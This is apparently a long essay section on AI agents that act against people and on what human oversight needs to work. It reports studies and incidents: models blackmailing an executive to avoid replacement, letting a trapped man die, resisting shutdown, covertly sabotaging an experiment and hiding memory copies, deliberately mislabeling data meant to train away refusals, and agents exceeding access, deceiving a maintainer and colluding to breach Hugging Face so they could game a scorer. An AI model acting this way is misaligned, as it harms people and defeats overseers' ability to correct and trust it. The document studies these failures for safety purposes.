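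A promise can change an AI's behaviour only if the AI expects the company to keep it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights lapses if the company ceases to exist, and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights. A company can also withdraw a promise. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its ability to guarantee safety. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the policy as designed to evolve with the company's understanding of the risks. Revising a safety policy in this way may be sensible, but it gives an AI less reason to rely on the company's other promises.

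Salib and Goldstein propose to address this problem through court enforcement, so that an AI need not rely on a company's goodwill. Under current law, a retired model has no standing to sue if its developer deletes it.

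## Tests and incidents in which AI agents acted against people in their way

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI agents in simulated jobs where a person stands between the agent and its goal. Since early 2026, agents have also acted against real people outside simulations. An agent may treat a person in its way as an obstacle to plan around, or as a threat whose reactions it has to predict. It may also use people as tools or ignore them. These behaviors can do just as much harm, but they don't fit the argument about obstacles.

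### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in the role of "Alex", an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it later that day, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to blackmail him, but the researchers removed most of the alternatives. In the scenario, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and the people next in line for his job agreed with him.

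The researchers varied whether the model was threatened with replacement and whether its assigned goal conflicted with the company's direction. For example, the model was instructed to serve American interests while the company moved towards a global outlook. In the invented city, the threat would be a plan to replace the grid controller tonight, and the conflict would be a decision by the council to stop limiting the load. A separate scenario gave the model a chance to leak confidential military blueprints to a rival company.

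With neither factor present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was in one of Llama 4 Maverick's 100 runs. A model that blackmailed people whenever it found a secret would have done so in this control condition too. The other conditions gave very different results. These figures for six of the models each come from 100 runs.

| Model | Both factors: blackmail | Replacement alone: blackmail | Goal conflict alone: leaking |
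|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

GPT-4.1's behavior was largely consistent with the argument about obstacles. It blackmailed Kyle when his plan endangered its assigned goal, but never when the plan endangered only the model itself. Claude Opus 4's 86% blackmail rate in the second condition is harder to explain. The model had no assigned goal there, and the emails described its replacement as having the same priorities and performing better. A system pursuing only its objective would have had little reason to prevent the replacement.

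The models' written reasoning suggests several explanations for this. Some models doubted the description of the new system. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake, and a few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a combination of these.

Blackmail works by changing what a person expects to happen, so a model that attempts it has to predict how Kyle will react. That makes him a threat in the game-theory sense. In another scenario, which Anthropic calls extremely contrived, he is only an obstacle. He is stuck in a server room with too little oxygen, and the agent can cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services, an ability meant for false alarms. With both factors present, nine of the ten models in the final count cancelled the alert in at least some runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs, Claude Opus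 4 in 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in almost none. The researchers had excluded models that cancelled alerts in more than 1% of control runs, since those models might have misunderstood the situation.

Direct instructions reduced the harmful behavior but did not stop it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate with both factors present fell from 96% to 37%. An instruction not to disclose confidential information reduced leaking from 96% to 75%. The assigned goal also affected how often the model leaked. Under a goal conflict alone, it leaked in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

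The models may also have realised that the scenario was not real. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4 another 500 times with a notice asking it to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the 107 runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs in which it called the situation a test.

If models behave better when they suspect a test, then tests underestimate how badly they would behave in actual use. This worry is reasonable, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour, and Anthropic says it can't be sure of the conclusion. Even in the runs that Claude Opus 4 called real, the blackmail rate was well below the 86% and 96% of the main experiment, so the notice may have had an effect of its own.

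Anthropic also warns that the prompts placed all the important facts close together, which may have led models to use the affair because it was there. Real jobs usually offer more options than failure or harm, and the models generally preferred an ethical route when they had one. When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in actual use. The experiment shows that, under pressure, many models of that generation would harm a person who stood in their way, but it can't show how often they would meet such pressure.

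### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

In a simpler experiment, with no secret to exploit, a model solves maths problems one at a time and learns partway through that asking for the next problem will shut it down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen leading models in what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive study of this kind. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

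Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in how the models responded when told to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

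Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, investigated why models do this. They work at Google DeepMind, and they rebuilt the test from transcripts that Palisade Research, which introduced it, had released. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's. A model complied only if it requested the next problem, and so triggered the shutdown, as its very next step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results over 1,000 runs per version were:

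| Version of the test | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else, and how to do so | 100% |
| The same, but told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. The result with wiping and replacement is especially informative because any wish to survive should have been strongest there.

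Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish a task their user had set and couldn't tell which of two instructions took priority. Gemini's reasoning supports this. Among the runs where it failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle in a third of those without an advance instruction and in 89% of those with an instruction to allow the shutdown. In a comment, one of them compares the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player would probably look for a way to take the key and keep playing.

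They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well even in their version of the test. They treat the original behaviour as a sign of accident risk (harm that neither the user nor the model intended) rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

Commenters on their post disagreed about what this proves. One argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is following exactly the instrumental reasoning theorists had predicted, and that explicit instructions fix only one instance at a time. One author replied that this was "narrow" instrumental convergence, since it depended on the task the model had just received. He was more worried about a model with its own goal that persisted across situations, because a user could not simply overrule such a goal with an instruction.

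Both points are sound, but the argument about obstacles needs only the narrow kind. A controller that resists suspension because tonight's instructions mention only the load still leaves the city without an override. The results do challenge the assumption of a fixed objective, because these models changed their behaviour completely once they were told which instruction took priority. But people must still foresee the conflict. The operators of the invented grid would have to tell the controller in advance that a suspension outranks the load limit. They would probably remember to do this for suspensions, but not for every other action that might get in its way.

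Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He gives four reasons why the study by Schlatter and colleagues is weak evidence that they would do so when their actions threatened an existential catastrophe:

- Nothing in the task could cause a catastrophe, or even significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task, which is too narrow a basis for a broad conclusion.
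- The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. This is true of the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown, but without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted too.
- Clearer instructions, or an explanation of why the shutdown was happening, removed the resistance in the models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested. Grok 4 was not among them.

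### New failures in the summer of 2026

The original blackmail test has become less informative about newer Claude models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the test, partly through changes in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in it. But when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose to about 7%, so the model may have refrained partly because it recognized the test.

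Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures. They imagined jobs in which an agent could do damage, had another AI model play the other people in simulations of those jobs, and refined the scenarios that produced interesting behaviour. They then ran each of the main agent scenarios 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an agent on a fictional research team has objected to an experiment because it believes the experiment would leave an AI model unable to withdraw its consent. The project leader tells the agent that the decision is final and restricts its right to post about the matter. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment so that it had no effect, reported that it had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked detailed questions. It had considered cancelling the job openly, but reasoned that this would alert the team, who would probably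 restart it. It treated its colleagues as threats even though its own survival was not at stake and nobody had told it to protect other models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted secretly, and only once. Open interference was far more common. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 13 runs, but told the team each time. Open interference still overrides a human decision, but people can then reverse it.

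A different kind of harm appeared when a fictional founder asked the agent to help him conceal a $35,000 payment to himself while he closed his company. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. These agents did what their user wanted and ignored the investors who would lose money, which supports the Brookings commentary's warning that obedience can be dangerous too. The founder was the obstacle in another run, in which GPT-5.5 discovered the fraud and warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. In a third run, GPT-5.5 refused to send the misleading notice, as OpenAI's published rules for its models require.

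Claude models also gave false answers more often when told that developers would use the true ones to train AI models not to refuse certain orders. Lynch and colleagues asked them to judge transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's order to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to support mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts when the prompt said that developers would use the correct label to train such refusals away, but in only 16.7% when it said that they would penalise the opposite label instead. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

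Some of these errors might have come from a vague question. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then refused to give a label. But even with a third label for declining the task, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer in 16.7% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%. The models plausibly treated the developers who would use the labels as people to work around. This matters for oversight because companies already use models to check other models' behaviour.

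In the last scenario, an agent used a person as a tool. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety claim. It raised this with its managers and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the subject. After the launch, it tried to email outside auditors, but the company's systems blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her how a human could pass it on, and helped her word a post to researchers at other companies.

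It also warned her that she might lose her job, and she had come to it several times of her own accord. Another AI played the employee, so it is hard to know how a real one would have responded. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count such coaching and counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. These were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in three of 20 runs, six other models did it once each, and six never did.

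These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave at work. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody found a version in which that model would misbehave. By their statistical method, a model that never misbehaves in only 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment most often, and it also wrote most often that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. Seven of those 12 runs included covert sabotage, as did four of the other eight. There were too few runs to establish whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

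### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library downloaded about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes this as an attempt to manipulate a person into giving up control over important software. Lynch and colleagues say that the agent was trying to coerce him into reversing his decision.

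On that interpretation, Shambaugh was an obstacle because the code needed a maintainer's approval, and the agent tried to influence him to get it. But the post could also have a less strategic explanation. A model trained on human writing may have continued a quarrel the way people online often do, without calculating that an attack would get its code accepted.

The owner's role is also uncertain. The owner later published the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), and Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that it was not explicitly designed to produce such behaviour. They conclude that malicious prompting does not appear to be the explanation. But readers can't tell from a prompt published afterwards whether it is complete, what else the owner told the agent, or whether the owner saw the post before it went out. Instructions can also make an attack more likely without mentioning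 one. The case is good evidence that an agent's output can harm someone who rejects its work, but weaker evidence that the agent chose to do so without encouragement.

Lynch and colleagues built a simulation inspired by the case and added a shutdown. They instructed the agent to comply gracefully if its operator wanted to switch it off. When the operator began to shut it down, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a public copy of its memory files. When told to remove the copy, it deleted the visible one and secretly kept another. The model treated the operator as a threat and hid what it was doing in anticipation of the operator's reaction. The simulation is clearer than the real case on this point because the researchers wrote the instructions and could read the model's reasoning.

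### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026 while giving agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations.

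Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models. These runs are not independent samples, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

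In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security monitoring then detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

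The maintainer was an obstacle because the code needed a human reviewer's approval, and he became a threat once the agent began hiding what it had done from people who might expose it. The agent also treated other people as tools by trying to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run its files. According to Scientific American, the institute called the sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

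According to AISI, the agents acted this way because they were trying to complete their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. This resembles Anthropic's blackmail test, where researchers deliberately made harm almost the only way to succeed. But the error can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside the limits. Nobody had told the agent not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people, because AISI had assumed that a model with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

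Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The term, like the genie in the Brookings commentary, suggests that the agents were not hostile to the maintainer, who was just an obstacle to the solution.

The agents were in an exercise full of simulated targets, and according to the institute's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its actions affected real people. If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, its deception was more like a move in a game than a decision to harm someone, though the maintainer would have faced the same malicious code either way. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested.

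### Counting incidents

Single cases can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more common, so the AISI-funded Loss of Control Observatory counts reports that users post online. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe how its prototype worked between October 2025 and March 2026.

The researchers' software searched X, formerly Twitter, and found about 3.4 million posts that mentioned an AI system together with signs of deception, disobedience or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means there is clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and ordinary error is a less plausible explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the report's credibility is in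 some doubt. After the researchers merged reports of the same event, 698 incidents with a score of at least 5 remained.

Almost three-quarters of these, 516, scored exactly 5. Only the matplotlib case reached 8, and none reached 9. To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. After correcting for chance, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint ratings slightly more than they agreed with each other. This suggests that the model applies the scale roughly as people would. It isn't evidence that the incidents happened as the posts describe, because screenshots can be fake and users can misunderstand what they saw.

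Monthly incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3, so more talk about AI is unlikely to account for the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that several companies released new agents during those months, and that more people using agents would produce more incidents even if each agent behaved as before. Nobody can calculate a rate of incidents without knowing how often people used these systems. The researchers also expect that many incidents go unreported, since company engineers often can't publish what happens at work.

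OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary that the organisation says does not represent its official views, gives the Observatory's total for July 2026 as over 300, nearly double the number in June. If the counting method hadn't changed, the monthly total would have fallen from 319 in the month to 12 March to about half that in June before rising again, which is hard to reconcile with a steady increase.

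In many of the Observatory's cases, the agent seems to have ignored people rather than worked against them. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of its user's emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. This is worrying, but the agent may have lost track of the instruction or failed to act on it. Cases where an agent got around a restriction fit the argument that people become obstacles somewhat better. After an operator revoked one agent's access to the chat service Discord, it took over another agent's account and kept posting. Even then, the agent may have treated the lost access as a technical fault to fix, without regard to the person who had revoked it.

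Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. The more severe harms were the hardest to attribute to a hidden goal. A coding agent at Amazon Web Services decided to delete and rebuild a system, which caused a 13-hour outage. Another agent misunderstood a request to clear temporary files and erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Poor understanding explains both incidents at least as well as strategy does. The damage from such a mistake depends largely on what the agent controls. If the hypothetical grid controller misread an instruction in the same way, it could black out a district without treating anyone there as an obstacle.

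## What human oversight needs in order to work

The user whose agent kept deleting emails could see what was going wrong and told the agent to stop. All that was missing was a command that worked. Oversight is effective only if a person can change what the system does, and that takes five things:

- information about what the system is doing and what has come of it;
- enough understanding to tell a good decision from a bad one;
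- time to judge a decision and act before its effects become irreversible;
- authority to overrule the system;
- a stop that works.

Oversight fails if any one of its five requirements is missing, however well the others are met. An operator of the hypothetical grid may have a perfect view of the load, ten years' experience and a reliable suspend button, but these don't help if her contract forbids her to press it. Moderate weaknesses also add up. If each requirement were met on 90% of evenings, independently of the others, all five would be met on only 59%.

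Loss of control can follow when one of them is missing, but how soon depends on the definition. For the UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of 40 independent experts, an unreliable stop is enough, whereas Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The panel's definition comes from a brief of September 2026, according to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). (Hindustan Times called the brief the panel's first report, but a preliminary report had come out in July.)

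Effective oversight rules out loss of control under both definitions, because it includes a working way to stop the system and people able to use it. But oversight can fail without clearly meeting either definition. Suppose the invented operators have a reliable button but stopped looking at the screen months ago. Their oversight is worthless, but anyone who walked in and noticed a problem could still stop the system. Failed oversight is therefore the broader category, and it probably comes first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that control will slip gradually, and it reserves level 5 of its scale for cases where corrective measures no longer work.

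Organisations rarely check whether they meet such requirements. In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) observes that oversight is not yet a measurable requirement with concrete expectations for intervention, reversibility and accountability. Much of the best evidence on how oversight fails comes from power stations, aircraft and stock markets. Oversight failed there even though the machines had no objective to protect from their operators, so a system that gained from weak oversight might not need to do much to weaken it.

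### Information from an independent source

At the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Water escaped for more than two hours while the operators, misled by a gauge, cut back the emergency supply that would have replaced it. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident criticised the operators' actions, but also their training, their written procedures and the design of the control room.

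The invented grid controller could mislead its operators in the same way if their screen showed a district as reconnected whenever the controller sent the command to reconnect it. A meter on the district's cable, with its own line to the control room, would show whether the homes had power. This separation matters even more if reassuring readings help the controller meet its objective.

Automation can also hide a developing fault. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that an automatic system may compensate for a failure until it no longer can, so the operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. If a transformer in the invented city were slowly failing, the controller might shift load away from it for weeks, and the operators would see steady readings until the blackout.

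### Understanding that fades with disuse

The main irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that could not be automated. These include noticing that the machine has gone wrong and taking over from it. Both are harder for someone who no longer does the job, because skills deteriorate without practice and an operator who takes over suddenly has no recent sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. She also warns that the first generation of supervisors learned by controlling the process manually, and that their successors will not have that experience. She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

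In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to take over. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. A stall warning sounded repeatedly, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They had full authority, working controls and enough time to recover if they had understood the situation at once.

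Experiments show that people can fail in this way even when the right answer is in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid was usually right, but students who had it missed about two-fifths of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed hardly any of them. Many students with the aid also followed its wrong advice, although it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate.

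Expertise helps people resist wrong suggestions from an automated system, but not enough, even when their job is to form their own opinion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

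Whether people check a machine also depends on its record and on what else they have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who studied this kind of complacency in simulated flight, found that people missed more failures of an automated monitor if its reliability had been constant than if it had varied. This happened only when they had other tasks to do at the same time. The finding suggests giving the overseer no other tasks, but Bainbridge's evidence is that even a highly motivated person can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens.

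Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* that people become complacent when they supervise a good but imperfect system, whereas the frequent errors of a poor system keep them alert. Oversight is therefore weakest in the range where many useful systems operate. They argue that complacency matters less for the parts of a job that a system clearly does better than people, so it makes sense to give people the parts they do better instead of asking them to supervise everything. This works when the concern is that a system will make mistakes in its task. It is less convincing when the system has the wrong objective, because it may be excellent at a task that nobody wanted done.

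### Ten thousand decisions a day

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes how a trader used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. As other programs bought and resold the same contracts among themselves, trading volume rose, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

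Economists still dispute how much of the crash that program caused, but nobody could have judged those trades one by one. An automatic mechanism at the futures exchange ended the fall by halting trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices steadied. The exchange's staff had decided in advance what sort of price movement should trigger a halt. Setting such rules beforehand is often the only kind of human control that a very fast system allows. It works only if people anticipate the right danger and a pause does little harm.

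A high volume of decisions can use up an overseer's time, just as speed can. In a hypothetical office, software makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Five reviewers each work six hours a day and spend two minutes on a case, so together they review 900 cases. If those cases are a random sample, about 9 are harmful. Reviewers who catch 80% of the harmful cases they see will stop about 7, and the other 93 will go through.

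| Invented change | Cases seen | Harmful cases seen | Harmful cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 9 | 7 |
| Reviewers catch every harmful case they see | 900 | 9 | 9 |
| The office doubles its staff to ten | 1,800 | 18 | 14 |
| Reviewers take one minute a case and catch only half | 1,800 | 18 | 9 |
| A filter picks 900 cases that include 60 harmful ones | 900 | 60 | 48 |

Better reviewers barely help, because the main problem is the cases they never see. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions at two minutes each would take 56 reviewers, who would still miss 20 harmful ones. If a rule required the existing five reviewers to approve every decision, a person would be in the loop each time but would have only 10.8 seconds per decision.

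Something similar may have happened at Cigna, an American health insurer. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying that its software did simple sorting and that the reviews took place after patients had been treated.

The filter in the last row of the table helps far more than extra staff, but the office has to trust it. The 40 harmful cases it leaves out may all be of one kind, which reviewers would then never see. If the filter is another AI model, it may also mislabel cases on purpose, as some Claude models did when told how developers would use the labels.

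Even the 80% is optimistic. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target and found that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Harmful cases are equally rare in the invented queue. If the reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the sound decisions they see, they reject about 45 sound decisions along with the 7 harmful ones. A manager who learns that six in seven rejections were mistakes may well tell them to reject fewer decisions.

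### Authority and a stop that works

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading recipients' annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular earnings could appear to have been overpaid. The scheme, which used ordinary rules rather than a learned system, sent unlawful demands to more than 400,000 people. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, recognised the error and wrote to the head of her department about it in early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years. Taylor had the information, understood it and had ample time, but she had no power to stop the demands, and the people with that power did not act on her warning.

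An organisation can also give someone formal authority but discourage them from using it. Suppose an operator of the invented grid may suspend the controller at any time, but she has to write a report each time and her bonus depends on uninterrupted service. She will probably wait until she is certain that a suspension is needed, which may be too late.

On 1 August 2012, staff at the trading firm Knight Capital had both the authority and the motive to intervene when its trading system malfunctioned. An update had missed one of the firm's eight servers, and that morning old code on it began sending large numbers of unintended orders to the market. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code there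 too and increased the losses. The firm's systems had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't treat them as alerts.

Knight's staff were improvising a way to stop the system while losses mounted. An overseer needs a stopping method that someone has already tested, that the system cannot disable, and that leaves things in a safe state. A five-second halt in futures trading easily meets the last requirement. Suspending the invented controller at the evening peak might cause a blackout if the staff have forgotten how to balance the load by hand. The operators would then have good reason not to press the suspend button, even if it worked.

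### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was the main one involved.

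METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate were helping one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows from OpenAI's technical report that opportunities to prevent it began much earlier.

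| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
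| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

In this failure, staff had time to act but apparently didn't understand what the activity could lead to. The on-call staff had two weeks between the June alert and the attack, and the team that noticed the earlier behaviour had about six. They also had information, and the on-call staff seem to have had the authority to stop the evaluation, since they decided not to. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, even after the attack the company at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

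Hindsight can make the June alert's importance seem more obvious than it was. A fair judgement of the people who dismissed it would need to consider how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, because staff who face mostly false alarms learn to discount them, as in the invented queue. But this evaluation tested models' ability to break into computer systems, so unexpected activity deserved more suspicion than it would in a test of a less dangerous skill, such as spelling.

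A developer's internal oversight does little for an outside victim until the developer notices what its agents are doing and tells someone. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, recounts that Hugging Face could see the attack but not who was responsible, and reported it to the police before learning that OpenAI's models had done it. Five days passed between the two companies' public disclosures.

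The intrusion also endangered some of the tools OpenAI used to see what the agents were doing. Axios reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool.

METR and Redwood also looked for the agents' motives in their written reasoning. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in order to trick or tamper with it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks, or shared infrastructure and credentials. Many wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of these agents apparently attacked Hugging Face because it had something that might help them score, not because they saw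 its staff as threats.

This evidence has the usual weakness of written reasoning, and the investigators had almost no data from outside that week in July. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded assessing how well its safeguards worked, and they didn't check the company's technical report. The finding about motive is therefore independent, but the account of the warnings OpenAI missed is the company's own.

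Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, quoted by Hindustan Times, says it was, because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, according to The Indian Express, because the agents were still trying to complete tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that the agents had persistent goals of their own. They concede, however, that companies have implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected.

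The UN definition fits the days when OpenAI didn't know what its agents were doing, since nobody can reliably stop something they haven't noticed. Bengio and colleagues' definition doesn't fit, because OpenAI regained control with tolerable losses. Neither definition requires a persistent goal, and a goal that lasted only as long as the test led 700 agents to enter another company's systems.

In a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. It therefore stresses the need to combine several layers of safeguards instead of recommending a single fix. That is sensible as long as the layers fail independently. If the monitoring credentials are stored with everything else, one breach can weaken several layers at once.

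### When a person in the loop helps

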